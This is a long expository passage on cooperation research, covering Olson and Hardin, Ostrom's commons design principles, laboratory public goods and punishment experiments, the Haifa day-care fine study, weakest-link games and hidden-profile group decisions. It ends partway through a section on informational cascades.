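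The comparison with children who worked side by side is the most informative, because it rules out effort alone as what makes a child feel that the other has earned a share. But adults have been telling these three-year-olds to share all their lives, and an experiment on present-day children can't show when the tendency arose or whether foraging produced it. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, building on the work of Sarah Hrdy, puts more weight on cooperative breeding. Human mothers relied on others to help raise their young, so infants who were good at engaging several carers were more likely to survive.

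## Shared resources: from Hardin in 1968 to Ostrom

People who share a fishery or a pasture need a way to restrain each other that doesn't depend on changing partners. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that such groups would never find one, and recommended that a government or a private owner take over the resource. This assumption was based largely on two arguments from the 1960s.

### Olson's groups and Hardin's pasture

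In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson attacked the belief that people with a common interest will act on it. Suppose a project costs C and brings the whole group a benefit V, of which one member gets a share F. That member will pay for the project alone only if

F × V > C.

Suppose repairing a sea wall costs 100 and is worth 300 to a village. A landowner who gets 40% of the benefit receives 120, so he will pay for the repair himself while his neighbours free ride. If thirty households benefit equally, each receives only 10, so nobody pays. Olson concluded that large groups seldom serve their own interests unless someone compels the members to contribute, or contributors get something that others don't, such as a trade union's insurance.

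A larger group does not always make free riding more tempting. If a fifth player joined the token game described earlier, each token would still pay everyone the same amount, so the temptation would not grow. Olson's reasoning is most convincing when members divide a fixed benefit, or when a group is so large that nobody notices who fails to contribute.

Three years later, in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin applied similar reasoning to a pasture open to all. Like the four herders described earlier, his herders gain from each animal they add, so they keep adding more until the grass is gone. Hardin's main concern was population growth, and he argued that people must give up the freedom to have as many children as they like.

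Hardin wrote that a society could sell the commons as private property, or keep it public and ration the right to use it by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He favored "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes. He had no faith in appeals to conscience, because people who hold back leave more for those who don't. A village that votes to limit its own herds seems to fit Hardin's phrase, but many of his readers saw only a choice between state control and private ownership.

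### A commons with rules

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom questioned that choice. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) treated Hardin's tragedy, the prisoner's dilemma and Olson's logic as three versions of one influential view, then looked at what users of shared resources had actually done.

The Swiss village of Törbel has shared its summer pastures for centuries. Under a rule from 1517, no villager could send more cows up the mountain than he had hay to feed through the winter, and anyone could check this by counting cows. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers had fought over the best sites until they made a list of them. Every September they drew lots for a starting place, and then each boat moved along by one site a day. Everyone got a turn at the good sites, and whoever's turn it was would soon notice an intruder. Ostrom also described failures, such as the Turkish fishery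 at Bodrum, where the number of boats grew and the users never agreed on limits.

Hardin described open access, in which anyone may use a resource and nobody has the right to stop them. Törbel's pasture is instead common property, which means a definite group owns it and makes rules for it. Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

Governments that overlooked this difference sometimes caused the tragedy they feared. Ostrom (1999) describes in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* how many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local limits on use lost their legal force, but the governments lacked the money and staff to guard the resources, which in practice became open to everyone. Local people then had little reason to limit their use, since they could not expect to benefit later.

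A study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that farmers with crude dams of mud, rock and sticks grew more than farmers served by modern concrete and iron works that national agencies ran. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and agencies may have built where conditions were harder. But the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that users can't organise themselves.

### The eight design principles

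Ostrom first hoped to find particular rules that worked everywhere. In hundreds of case studies, she and her colleagues found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how, when or how much users may take. The rules that went with success varied from place to place. They found no group that relied on defecting permanently after one defection, the strategy that had made repeated cooperation so easy to prove in theory.

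Ostrom therefore looked for more general features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. She identified eight and called them design principles, though the people using the systems did not necessarily have these principles in mind.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against later research. They coded 77 cases for which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles into two parts each. Few cases had information on every principle, so the totals below differ by principle.

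| Principle | Failure it helps prevent | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear limits on who may use the resource | Outsiders take what members save | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1B. Clear limits of the resource itself | Users dispute what the rules cover | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | Rules permit harmful use or forbid harmless use | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
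| 2B. Benefits match contributions | Members who do most of the work give up | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | Rules go out of date, or users reject them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4A. Monitors watch the resource and its users | Nobody notices cheating | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | Guards neglect their work | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
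| 5. Penalties start small and grow | One slip drives a member out, or repeat offenders carry on | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Quarrels grow until joint work stops | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government accepts users' right to make rules | Officials overrule local agreements | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Large systems have several levels of organisation | Neighbouring groups shift problems onto each other | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

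Every principle was associated with success, only weakly for nested levels and most strongly for monitors who answer to the users. Two forests in Nepal illustrate why such monitors may matter. At Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid two guards and supervised them. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say over their work, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, so people had little respect for the rules.

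Good rules can make monitoring almost effortless. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water neighbouring fields in sequence, so everyone can see who is taking water. Some communities in New Mexico divide water by landholding in good years, in line with the work each member owes, but in dry years they make sure everyone has enough to survive. Written rules are not enough, though. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

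Some researchers think Ostrom's principles are too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel use overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, because a fixed boundary would be useless when the rain falls elsewhere. In a district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend time reaching agreement rather than imposing penalties, and relied on ties of family, church and shared labour. Cox and colleagues found that most of the criticism was theoretical. They reviewed 91 studies and rated their support for the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73 overall, but 2.33 for the nine purely abstract studies.

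The counts in the table don't prove that the principles cause success. A researcher who knows that a village has prospered may look harder for good rules there, and the condition of a resource can also affect which rules people adopt. In a study of 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. The principles also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter.

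In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues studied combinations of Ostrom's principles in 69 cases. Limits on who may use a resource mattered more when the resource moves, as fish do, while monitoring mattered more when it stays in place, as a forest does. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits that match contributions were important in all the settings they studied.

### Talk and sanctions in the laboratory

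In real communities, talking and punishment often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) separated them in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought agreements were only words unless someone could enforce them.

In the game behind these experiments, each player divides e tokens between a safe job and a shared resource. A player who puts x tokens into the resource earns

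w(e − x) + (x / X) × F(X),

where w is the wage per token, X is the total everyone puts into the resource, and F(X) is what the resource yields. Suppose there are eight players, the wage is 5 cents and F(X) is 23X − 0.25X². The group does best with 36 tokens in the resource, which earn 324 cents more there than at work. At the Nash equilibrium, however, each player puts in 8, for a total of 64, and the extra earnings fall to 128 cents. The players have wasted about 60% of what the resource could have given them.

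Ostrom, Walker and Gardner compared talk alone, sanctions alone and the two together. *Beyond Markets and States* reports that isolated, anonymous players took too much from the shared resource, and that they took less and earned more jointly when they were allowed to talk. In theory, talk should have made no difference, because players can freely make promises and gain by breaking them.

Talk helps less when each person can do more damage. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman, 2014) describes experiments in which players could talk before every round. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each reached nearly 100% of the best possible net return, while groups whose members had 25 tokens each reached about 60%.

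Going by the numbers above, the reason may be that a cheat with more tokens can do the others more harm. If the other seven players keep to their share of the 36 tokens, a cheat does best by putting in about 20, which cuts each other player's extra earnings from about 40 cents to 23. A cheat with only 10 tokens can cut them no further than 34 cents.

With sanctions alone, players in the 1992 experiment willingly paid to fine those who took too much, but the cost of the fines used up most of the group's gain. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible return, even after paying for the fines. Some of the institutions Ostrom saw in the field fit the theory of repeated games, according to the Nobel Prize (2018) summary of her work, but people there and in the laboratory punished more readily than selfish players would.

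Later experiments agree that talk helps but disagree about how much fines add to it. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, fines did not increase cooperation or yield, whether or not players could talk, while agreements did much more to solve the problem. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020) found that the threat of punishment did help people keep their agreements. Their players gained different amounts from cooperating, and most groups chose terms that seemed equal over terms that would earn the most, so total earnings stayed well below the maximum. The next section covers whether fines help in public goods games.

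In 2021 Håkonsson and colleagues used a board game to study what people need to know about a shared resource. The players were Maasai livestock owners, who knew the problem from their own lives. Information about the state of the pasture helped, but the players needed information about each other's actions to avoid collapse. Herders can see from bare ground that there are too many animals, but not whose they are. They also can't tell whether others are holding back, and they have little reason to hold back themselves if a neighbour's cows will eat the grass they save.

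### How far self-government can reach

Ostrom's communities were mostly small enough for people to know or at least recognise each other. She and her colleagues acknowledged that standard theory's gloomy predictions are fairly accurate when users are strangers and can't talk. Larger societies need a substitute for personal knowledge.

Turchin, in *Work on Cooperation and Collective Action*, summarises a 2026 preprint by Sandeford and colleagues which argues that formal institutions produce cooperation. In their model, people in denser populations have more contacts than they can manage through personal acquaintance, so they need formal rules. The model predicts that social complexity grows with the sixth root of population, so a society with 64 times as many people should be about twice as complex. Data on hundreds of past societies support the prediction, but this pattern can't show that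 the institutions produced the cooperation.

Global resources are harder to manage than local ones. Nobody can stop a country from using the atmosphere, and no world government can make countries keep a promise to cut emissions. Even local self-government often relies on outside authority. For example, the irrigation communities of New Mexico still share water under agreements that courts approved more than a century ago.

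Ostrom's answer was polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make decisions. Local groups try out rules in parallel, while larger bodies settle conflicts between them, supply scientific knowledge and regulate resources that no local group can manage alone. But a country that gains by polluting can still refuse to take part at the highest level.

Institutions can also decay without an outside shock, sometimes because of their own success. A community that manages its water well may attract newcomers who never experienced the shortages that led to the rules. Changing the rules takes time and agreement, so people keep them after they have stopped working. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that customs that are no longer useful can survive as a way to protect rank. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson added that stable societies accumulate interest groups,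 which win privileges for their members at everyone else's expense.

Decay may be harder to reverse than to prevent. Suppose a village needs 60 households to start a patrol but only 40 to keep it going. The patrol survives if membership falls from 70 to 50, but if it falls to 39, the patrol stops, and a return to 50 won't restart it. Letting users change the rules helps, as Ostrom's third principle suggests, but those who profit from the old rules may have the most influence. Ostrom argued that ruin is not inevitable, which a single lasting commons is enough to establish. She didn't claim that communities always succeed.

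Verschure raises a different objection, that managing a resource is only one kind of collaboration. Fishers already know that they want fish next year, whereas a research team has to work out what it is looking for. But most of Ostrom's principles concern the group rather than the resource. A research team also needs to know who belongs to it, whether credit matches effort, who can change the rules and how to settle a quarrel. Ostrom made this case with the biologist David Sloan Wilson and Michael Cox in a 2013 paper that extended the principles to groups of almost any kind. The principles would help less when members disagree about the goal itself, as in an orchestra that can't agree on what sort of music to play.

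## Laboratory groups, from the 1980s: why contributions fall

Members of a group can agree on a goal, want it and still stop contributing to it. Economists have observed this in the laboratory since the 1980s, mostly with versions of the token game described earlier. Four people sit at separate screens and don't know who the others are. Each decides how many of 20 tokens to put into the common project, sees the result and plays again with 20 new tokens, usually for about ten rounds. At the end, the experimenter exchanges their earnings for money.

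If all the players were selfish and understood the game, nobody would contribute anything. Around 1980 the American sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames found that people who faced such a choice only once gave roughly half of what they had. Economists then had participants play the game repeatedly, and contributions fell. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combined data from 237 repeated games with 17,940 participants. On average, people began by giving 49% of their tokens, and this fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, which would bring a group down to about 27% by the tenth round.

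### People who give a little less than others

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, suggested that many players want to match the others but fall slightly short. They asked 44 students in Zurich how many tokens they would give if the other three gave 0 on average, if they gave 1, and so on up to 20. To make the answers count, a die picked one member of each group, who then had to give the amount they had listed for the average the other three actually gave. The students played only once, so they had nothing to gain from a good reputation. A selfish player would answer 0 to all 21 questions.

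Thirteen students did exactly that. Half of the students, 22, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. But only four students matched the others exactly throughout, and the conditional cooperators offered more than the others' average in only 12% of their answers.

A small bias of this kind is enough to make cooperation break down. If all four members give 10 tokens in the first round, and each then gives 80% of the previous round's average, each member's contribution falls to 8 tokens in the second round and 6.4 in the third.

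| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens each member gives | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Tokens each member earns | 26 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 20.8 |

By round 10 the members have lost most of what they gained by cooperating, although none of them is a free rider. A single free rider has much the same effect. If three members exactly match the whole group's average from the previous round and the fourth gives nothing, the average falls by a quarter each round.

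In 2010 Fischbacher and Gächter tested this explanation in repeated play. They had 140 students answer the same kind of questions, then play ten rounds with changing partners and say in each round what they expected the others to give. The students lowered their expectations as they saw contributions fall, and on average they gave less than they expected from others. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that contributions would decline even in a group without free riders.

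### Players who are still learning the game

Burton-Chellew and West think that many players give at the start because they misjudge what giving costs, and stop as they find out. The cost is surprisingly hard to notice. In the four-person game, a player's own decision can change her earnings by at most 12 tokens, while the other three can change them by 24. If she gives more in a round when the others also happen to give more, her earnings may well rise. The share of the possible range of earnings that a player controls is

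(1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r(N − 1)],

where N is the number of players and r is what each token in the project pays each of them. This comes to one third in the four-person game, where r is 0.4. Players with more control should learn faster, so contributions should fall fastest in small groups with a low return.

Burton-Chellew and West tested this by having people put money into a "black box" without telling them that their earnings depended on other players. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where a player's own choice controls 43% of the range of their possible earnings, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In groups of twelve with the same return, where it controls only 12%, contributions ended at just over 50%. Disappointment with others can't explain the decline in the small groups, because the players didn't know that others affected their earnings.

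The same measure also predicted how fast contributions fell in the 237 ordinary games, but this is weaker evidence because generosity might also explain it. A higher return makes giving cheaper, and in a larger group each token helps more people, so generous players might keep giving for longer. But generosity can't explain the results of ten other games, where each token paid its giver more than it cost. Giving everything was best for the player and for everyone else, yet people started by giving only 66%.

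In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two explanations by changing what players saw after each round. In Lausanne, 616 participants played the ordinary four-person game. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what the others in their group had given. Anyone who understands the rules can work out their earnings from the contributions, so seeing both should have made no difference, but contributions fell faster in groups that saw both than in groups that saw only contributions.

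Before the main game, the participants also played one round with computers that chose at random. Giving tokens to a computer helps nobody, but 82% of participants gave some, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin later asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give, only 25% correctly said no.

This is good evidence that confusion matters, but it doesn't rule out conditional cooperation. Contributions fell by about 1 percentage point per round in groups that were given no information and by 1.9 in groups that saw what others gave. The difference could be due to chance, but the no-information condition had only 21 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

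Wang, Li and colleagues (*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, 2024) made participants answer a quiz correctly before they could play. They gave more to people than to computers, which suggests that they cared about the people. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (*Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, 2024) replied that 74% of the participants in one of Wang's two experiments had still answered incorrectly when asked which contribution was most profitable. Fosgaard and Wengström (*Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, 2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they couldn't show that the quiz had reduced confusion. An experiment in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* did have such a comparison, and telling players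 which strategies would earn most for themselves and for the group made no statistically significant difference to what they gave.

An older result is also hard to explain if contributions fall only because players learn that giving loses money. In 1988 the economist James Andreoni let groups finish ten rounds and then surprised them by announcing that they would play again. Contributions jumped back up. Players who had learned to keep their tokens should have gone on keeping them, though confused players might have taken the restart for a new game.

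Confusion probably raises early contributions and speeds up the decline, but nobody has settled how much of either it explains. The answer affects how to prevent the decline, because conditional cooperators may keep giving if they have good reason to believe that others will, whereas selfish learners will do so only if the payoffs change.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment* (2000) added a second stage to each round. After seeing what the others had given, players could pay to reduce another player's earnings, and nobody received the deducted money. A selfish player who will never meet the free rider again has no reason to pay for this, so the threat should not have been credible.

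Contributions rose when players could punish each other. When players changed groups every round, they gave an average of 19% of their tokens without punishment and 58% with it. When they stayed in the same group, the averages were 38% and 85%. Fehr and Gächter report that players punished free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. In their stricter experiment for *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), no two players met more than once, but 84% of the 240 students still punished somebody at least once. Participants said they would be angry with free riders in hypothetical scenarios, which may be why they paid to punish real ones.

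Punishment creates its own free-rider problem. Suppose a contributor spends 5 tokens to take 15 from a free rider, who then gives 10 tokens to the project in every later round. Each of the others gains 4 tokens per round from this, so the punisher is 1 token behind after one round and 3 ahead after two. The other two contributors are ahead from the first round because they didn't pay for the punishment. Contributing to the project but leaving the punishment to others is called second-order free riding, and if all the contributors do it, no one punishes the original free rider.

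The same example shows why punishment may take a long time to benefit the group. The punishment destroys 20 tokens, including the punisher's 5, while the new contributions leave the group only 6 tokens better off per round, so it takes four rounds for the group to come out ahead. In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Groups that could punish earned less than groups that couldn't in the short games, but more in the long ones, because nearly everyone eventually contributed and members rarely had to punish anybody.

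Punished players may also retaliate. Fehr and Gächter ruled this out by keeping players from recognising one another from one round to the next. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which players could punish whoever had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, and contributors became less willing to punish free riders.

Some players even punish those who give the most. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found this in a 2008 study of 1,120 participants, mostly students, in 16 cities. Each group of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens in six of the cities, rounded to whole tokens.

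| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9 | 18 |
| Zurich | 9 | 16 |
| Melbourne | 5 | 14 |
| Istanbul | 5 | 7 |
| Muscat | 10 | 10 |
| Athens | 6 | 6 |

In every city, players punished free riders. The cities differed far more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and common in Muscat and Athens, where it cancelled out the benefit of punishing free riders. Some of it was probably revenge by people who had been punished earlier and guessed that a high contributor was responsible. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people trust the law less and are readier to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. But a few dozen students can't represent a country, and the cities also differ in many other ways.

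Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 participants choose between a group with sanctions and one without before each of 30 rounds. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. Contributions in the group without sanctions collapsed, and its members gradually moved to the other group. By the last round, about 93% of participants were in the group with sanctions and gave nearly all their tokens. Many newcomers began to punish free riders soon after they arrived. Once nearly everyone contributes, being willing to punish costs very little, so second-order free riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others, gain hardly anything.

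Each of these experiments changed one or two features of the game, so it is hard to tell how far their results apply to other groups. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once, with 7,100 people recruited online. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played up to 30 rounds, and the researchers ran each version of the game with and without punishment.

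Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what people earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. In a second set of experiments, average earnings fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be due to chance. The effect varied widely across the 20 versions in this second set, and punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst.

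Whether players could talk was by far the best predictor of how well a group with punishment would do. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could talk, so the 2008 finding about 50 rounds may not hold for silent groups in general. How much harm a punisher could do per coin hardly mattered, though researchers have studied this closely. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of the new experiments. None did better than a statistical model trained on the earlier experiments, and the academics did no better than the laypeople. A manager's intuition that fines will help is probably unreliable too.

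### When a fine becomes a price

Players in these games know that a punishment comes from someone who disapproves, and that nobody makes money from it. A fine from an organisation can look more like a bill. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents came after closing time and a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published figures.

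| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and didn't fall when it ended. One explanation is that the fine weakened a norm. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher and might feel guilty. Once it was introduced, 10 shekels bought extra childcare, for less than a babysitter charged for an hour. On this account, the guilt didn't return when the fine was removed. Economists call this crowding out, because a payment drives out a moral reason to behave well.

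Gneezy and Rustichini preferred an explanation based on what parents knew. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often, and perhaps feared that the centre would exclude their child. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested the limits. The explanation also suggests an advantage of the graduated penalties in Ostrom's commons, where someone given a small first fine can expect a bigger one for breaking the rules again.

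The evidence since then is mixed. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), the same two economists repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness again rose with the fine and stayed high after it ended, and it rose most among families who had often been late before. But in a 2020 online survey that described the day-care situation, people said a fine would make them late less often. This gives some reason to doubt that the effect is general, but it doesn't refute the Haifa result, because respondents didn't face a teacher waiting at the door.

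In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Those who didn't do it kept the money but left their partner with extra work. Having to compensate the partner made no difference on average, because it affected people in opposite ways. Selfish participants did the task more often when they had to pay compensation, while those who cared about others did it less often. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, it made those who cared about others more likely to do the task. People may therefore be more likely to treat a fine as a price when it goes to the person harmed. This can't fully explain the result in Haifa, where the day-care owner received the fine and the teacher who stayed late got nothing.

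### The weakest link

Burton-Chellew and Guérin suspect that many players mistake the token game for one in which the best choice depends on what others do. The stag hunt is such a game, and the weakest-link game extends it to groups whose result depends on whoever does least. For example, an aircraft can't leave until the slowest crew preparing it has finished, so the other crews gain nothing by hurrying.

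In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied this with groups of 14 to 16 students. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (the student's own effort).

If everyone chooses effort level 7, each earns $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Someone who drops to 6 while the others choose 7 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the group's lowest effort falls. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 earns only 10 cents. A player always does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. Everyone choosing the same level is therefore a Nash equilibrium at each of the seven levels, and everyone prefers the one at 7.

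In the first round about a third of the students chose an effort of 7, but each of the seven groups had at least one member who chose 4 or less. The experimenters announced the lowest choice after each round, and students who had chosen more cut their effort. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round 72% of students chose 1.

Large groups fail at this for the same reason as the ten stag hunters described earlier. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays better only if the chance that they all choose 7 is more than 50%. A single partner therefore needs to be just over 50% likely to choose 7, but each of fourteen others must be more than 95% likely to do so. Players who suspect that others are making the same calculation have even more reason to choose a low number.

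When some of the students then played in fixed pairs, 12 of the 14 pairs reached 7. Each student now had only one other person to worry about, and could show that person by example that it was safe to choose a high number. The students had not become less selfish or better at arithmetic. Practice in the large group had not brought them to 7. In another part of the experiment, effort was free for a few rounds and nearly everyone chose 7, but the groups fell back to low effort when effort cost money again.

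Fines are poorly suited to this problem, since members who choose 1 are only protecting themselves and would choose 7 if they trusted the rest. Building that trust while the group is small helps more. Roberto Weber (2006) started with pairs, let them settle on high effort, and slowly added members who had seen how the group had played. Some of these groups still had high effort with twelve members, while groups that started with twelve fell to the lowest effort. Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel (2016) let players choose whom to interact with, so they could leave out anyone who made little effort. Even groups of 24 then reached high effort, because players had to make an effort to be included.

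## How groups fail to share and keep knowledge, from 1985

A group can choose badly even when all its members work hard and want the same result, because each of them knows only some of the facts. It can also lose skills that its members once had. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have found several ways these failures happen.

### Discussing what everyone already knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, describe three people who must choose between options A and B. Seven arguments favor A and four favor B, all equally convincing. All three people know the four arguments for B, but only one argument for A is known to everyone. Each also knows two more for A that the others don't.

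| | Arguments for A | Arguments for B |
|---|---|---|
| Member X knows | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Member Y knows | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Member Z knows | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together know | seven | four |

Suppose each member of a group knows three arguments for A and four for B, so they all prefer B. Together they know more arguments for A, and they would all prefer it if they shared everything they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and members can discover it only by talking to each other. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses a similar example to point out that a vote can't reveal a hidden profile, even if confident members get more weight.

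Stasser and Titus had students at Miami University read about three candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read only two of A's good points and did not see most of a rival's bad points. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, although the researchers had warned participants that others might know things they didn't. All seven had started with at least two members who favoured A. In one version, discussion increased support for the wrong candidate from 61% of members to 75%.

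Chance explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any argument they know. An argument that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while one that all three know has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), because all three would have to leave it out. In the example above, the group would hear an average of 2.6 arguments for B and 2.5 for A, although A has almost twice as many. Members also tend to bring up arguments for the option they already prefer.

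But a careful listener would still narrowly get the right answer, because after that discussion each member would know an average of 4.2 arguments for A, including their own three, and four for B. So what people do with what they hear also matters. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!*, cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged everything, because people are drawn to information that fits their first preference. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* suggests another reason, that people don't correct for hearing the same argument several times.

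Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups fail because their members want different things from a candidate. They gave every characteristic a fixed value and paid all members according to the candidate their group chose. Groups that could bring their notes nearly always chose correctly, but most groups that relied on memory still failed. In a second experiment, the list of characteristics was shorter. Based on what people could remember, the researchers calculated that over 75% of groups should succeed, but only 35% did.

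The main cause was faulty memory. If someone misremembers a fact that only they have read, nobody else can correct it, as they could if everyone had read it. The best choice depends on these unshared facts. Groups also have a fairly sensible reason to spend so much time on shared information, because that is where they notice contradictions.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of their unique information members pooled, but at only 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on it. Mentioning each private fact once therefore seems to matter more than cutting down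 on repetition. Jarrett (2009) describes another review, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which found that groups spent most of their time on information that members already had in common.

Groups can make better decisions when they exchange facts before preferences. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups that did this found the best option, compared with 7% of groups that started with preferences. Assigning each member a candidate to defend brought out more private information but didn't improve decisions, whereas having a member who disagreed with the others improved both information sharing and decisions. In their own study, Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their choice had turned out badly and explain why, which also improved both. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models share many of these weaknesses.

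### Knowing who knows what

Groups also do better at hidden profiles when members know who has which information. In 1985 the American psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for a group's shared record of who knows what, together with the knowledge each member holds. One partner in a couple may keep track of birthdays while the other keeps track of the car. Together they remember more than either could alone, as long as each knows what to ask the other.

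Diane Wei Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested the idea in 1995 by teaching students to assemble a radio, some alone and others in groups of three. A week later, all the students built one in groups of three, and those who had trained together remembered more and made fewer mistakes. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three look for the culprit in a criminal case. Groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had private clues, while groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues.

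Knowing whom to ask helps little if that person is too busy to answer. Gupta (2022), in *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence*, analysed 18 months of records from 476 open-source software teams and found that heavy workloads harmed code quality most in teams that coordinated their attention poorly.

Specialisation also makes a group vulnerable to departures. Suppose ten people can each remember 100 things. If 20 are common to everyone and the other 80 are different for each person, the group knows 820 things but loses 80 whenever someone leaves. If two people share each specialism, the group knows only 420 things but can lose any one member without losing any knowledge. A departure in either case leaves the others with an outdated idea of whom to ask.

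### Copying other people's choices

People often see what others have chosen without hearing why. A visitor to a strange town picks the fuller of two restaurants, which makes it look even more popular to the next visitor. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed that sensible people who copy each other this way can end up ignoring almost all the evidence they have between them. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch separately showed the same thing that year and called it an informational cascade.

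Suppose one of the two restaurants is better, and at first it is equally likely to be either one. Each diner has a private hint, such as a friend's tip, that is right two times in three. They choose one after another and see all earlier choices, but not the hints behind them. If the evidence is tied, they follow their own hint.

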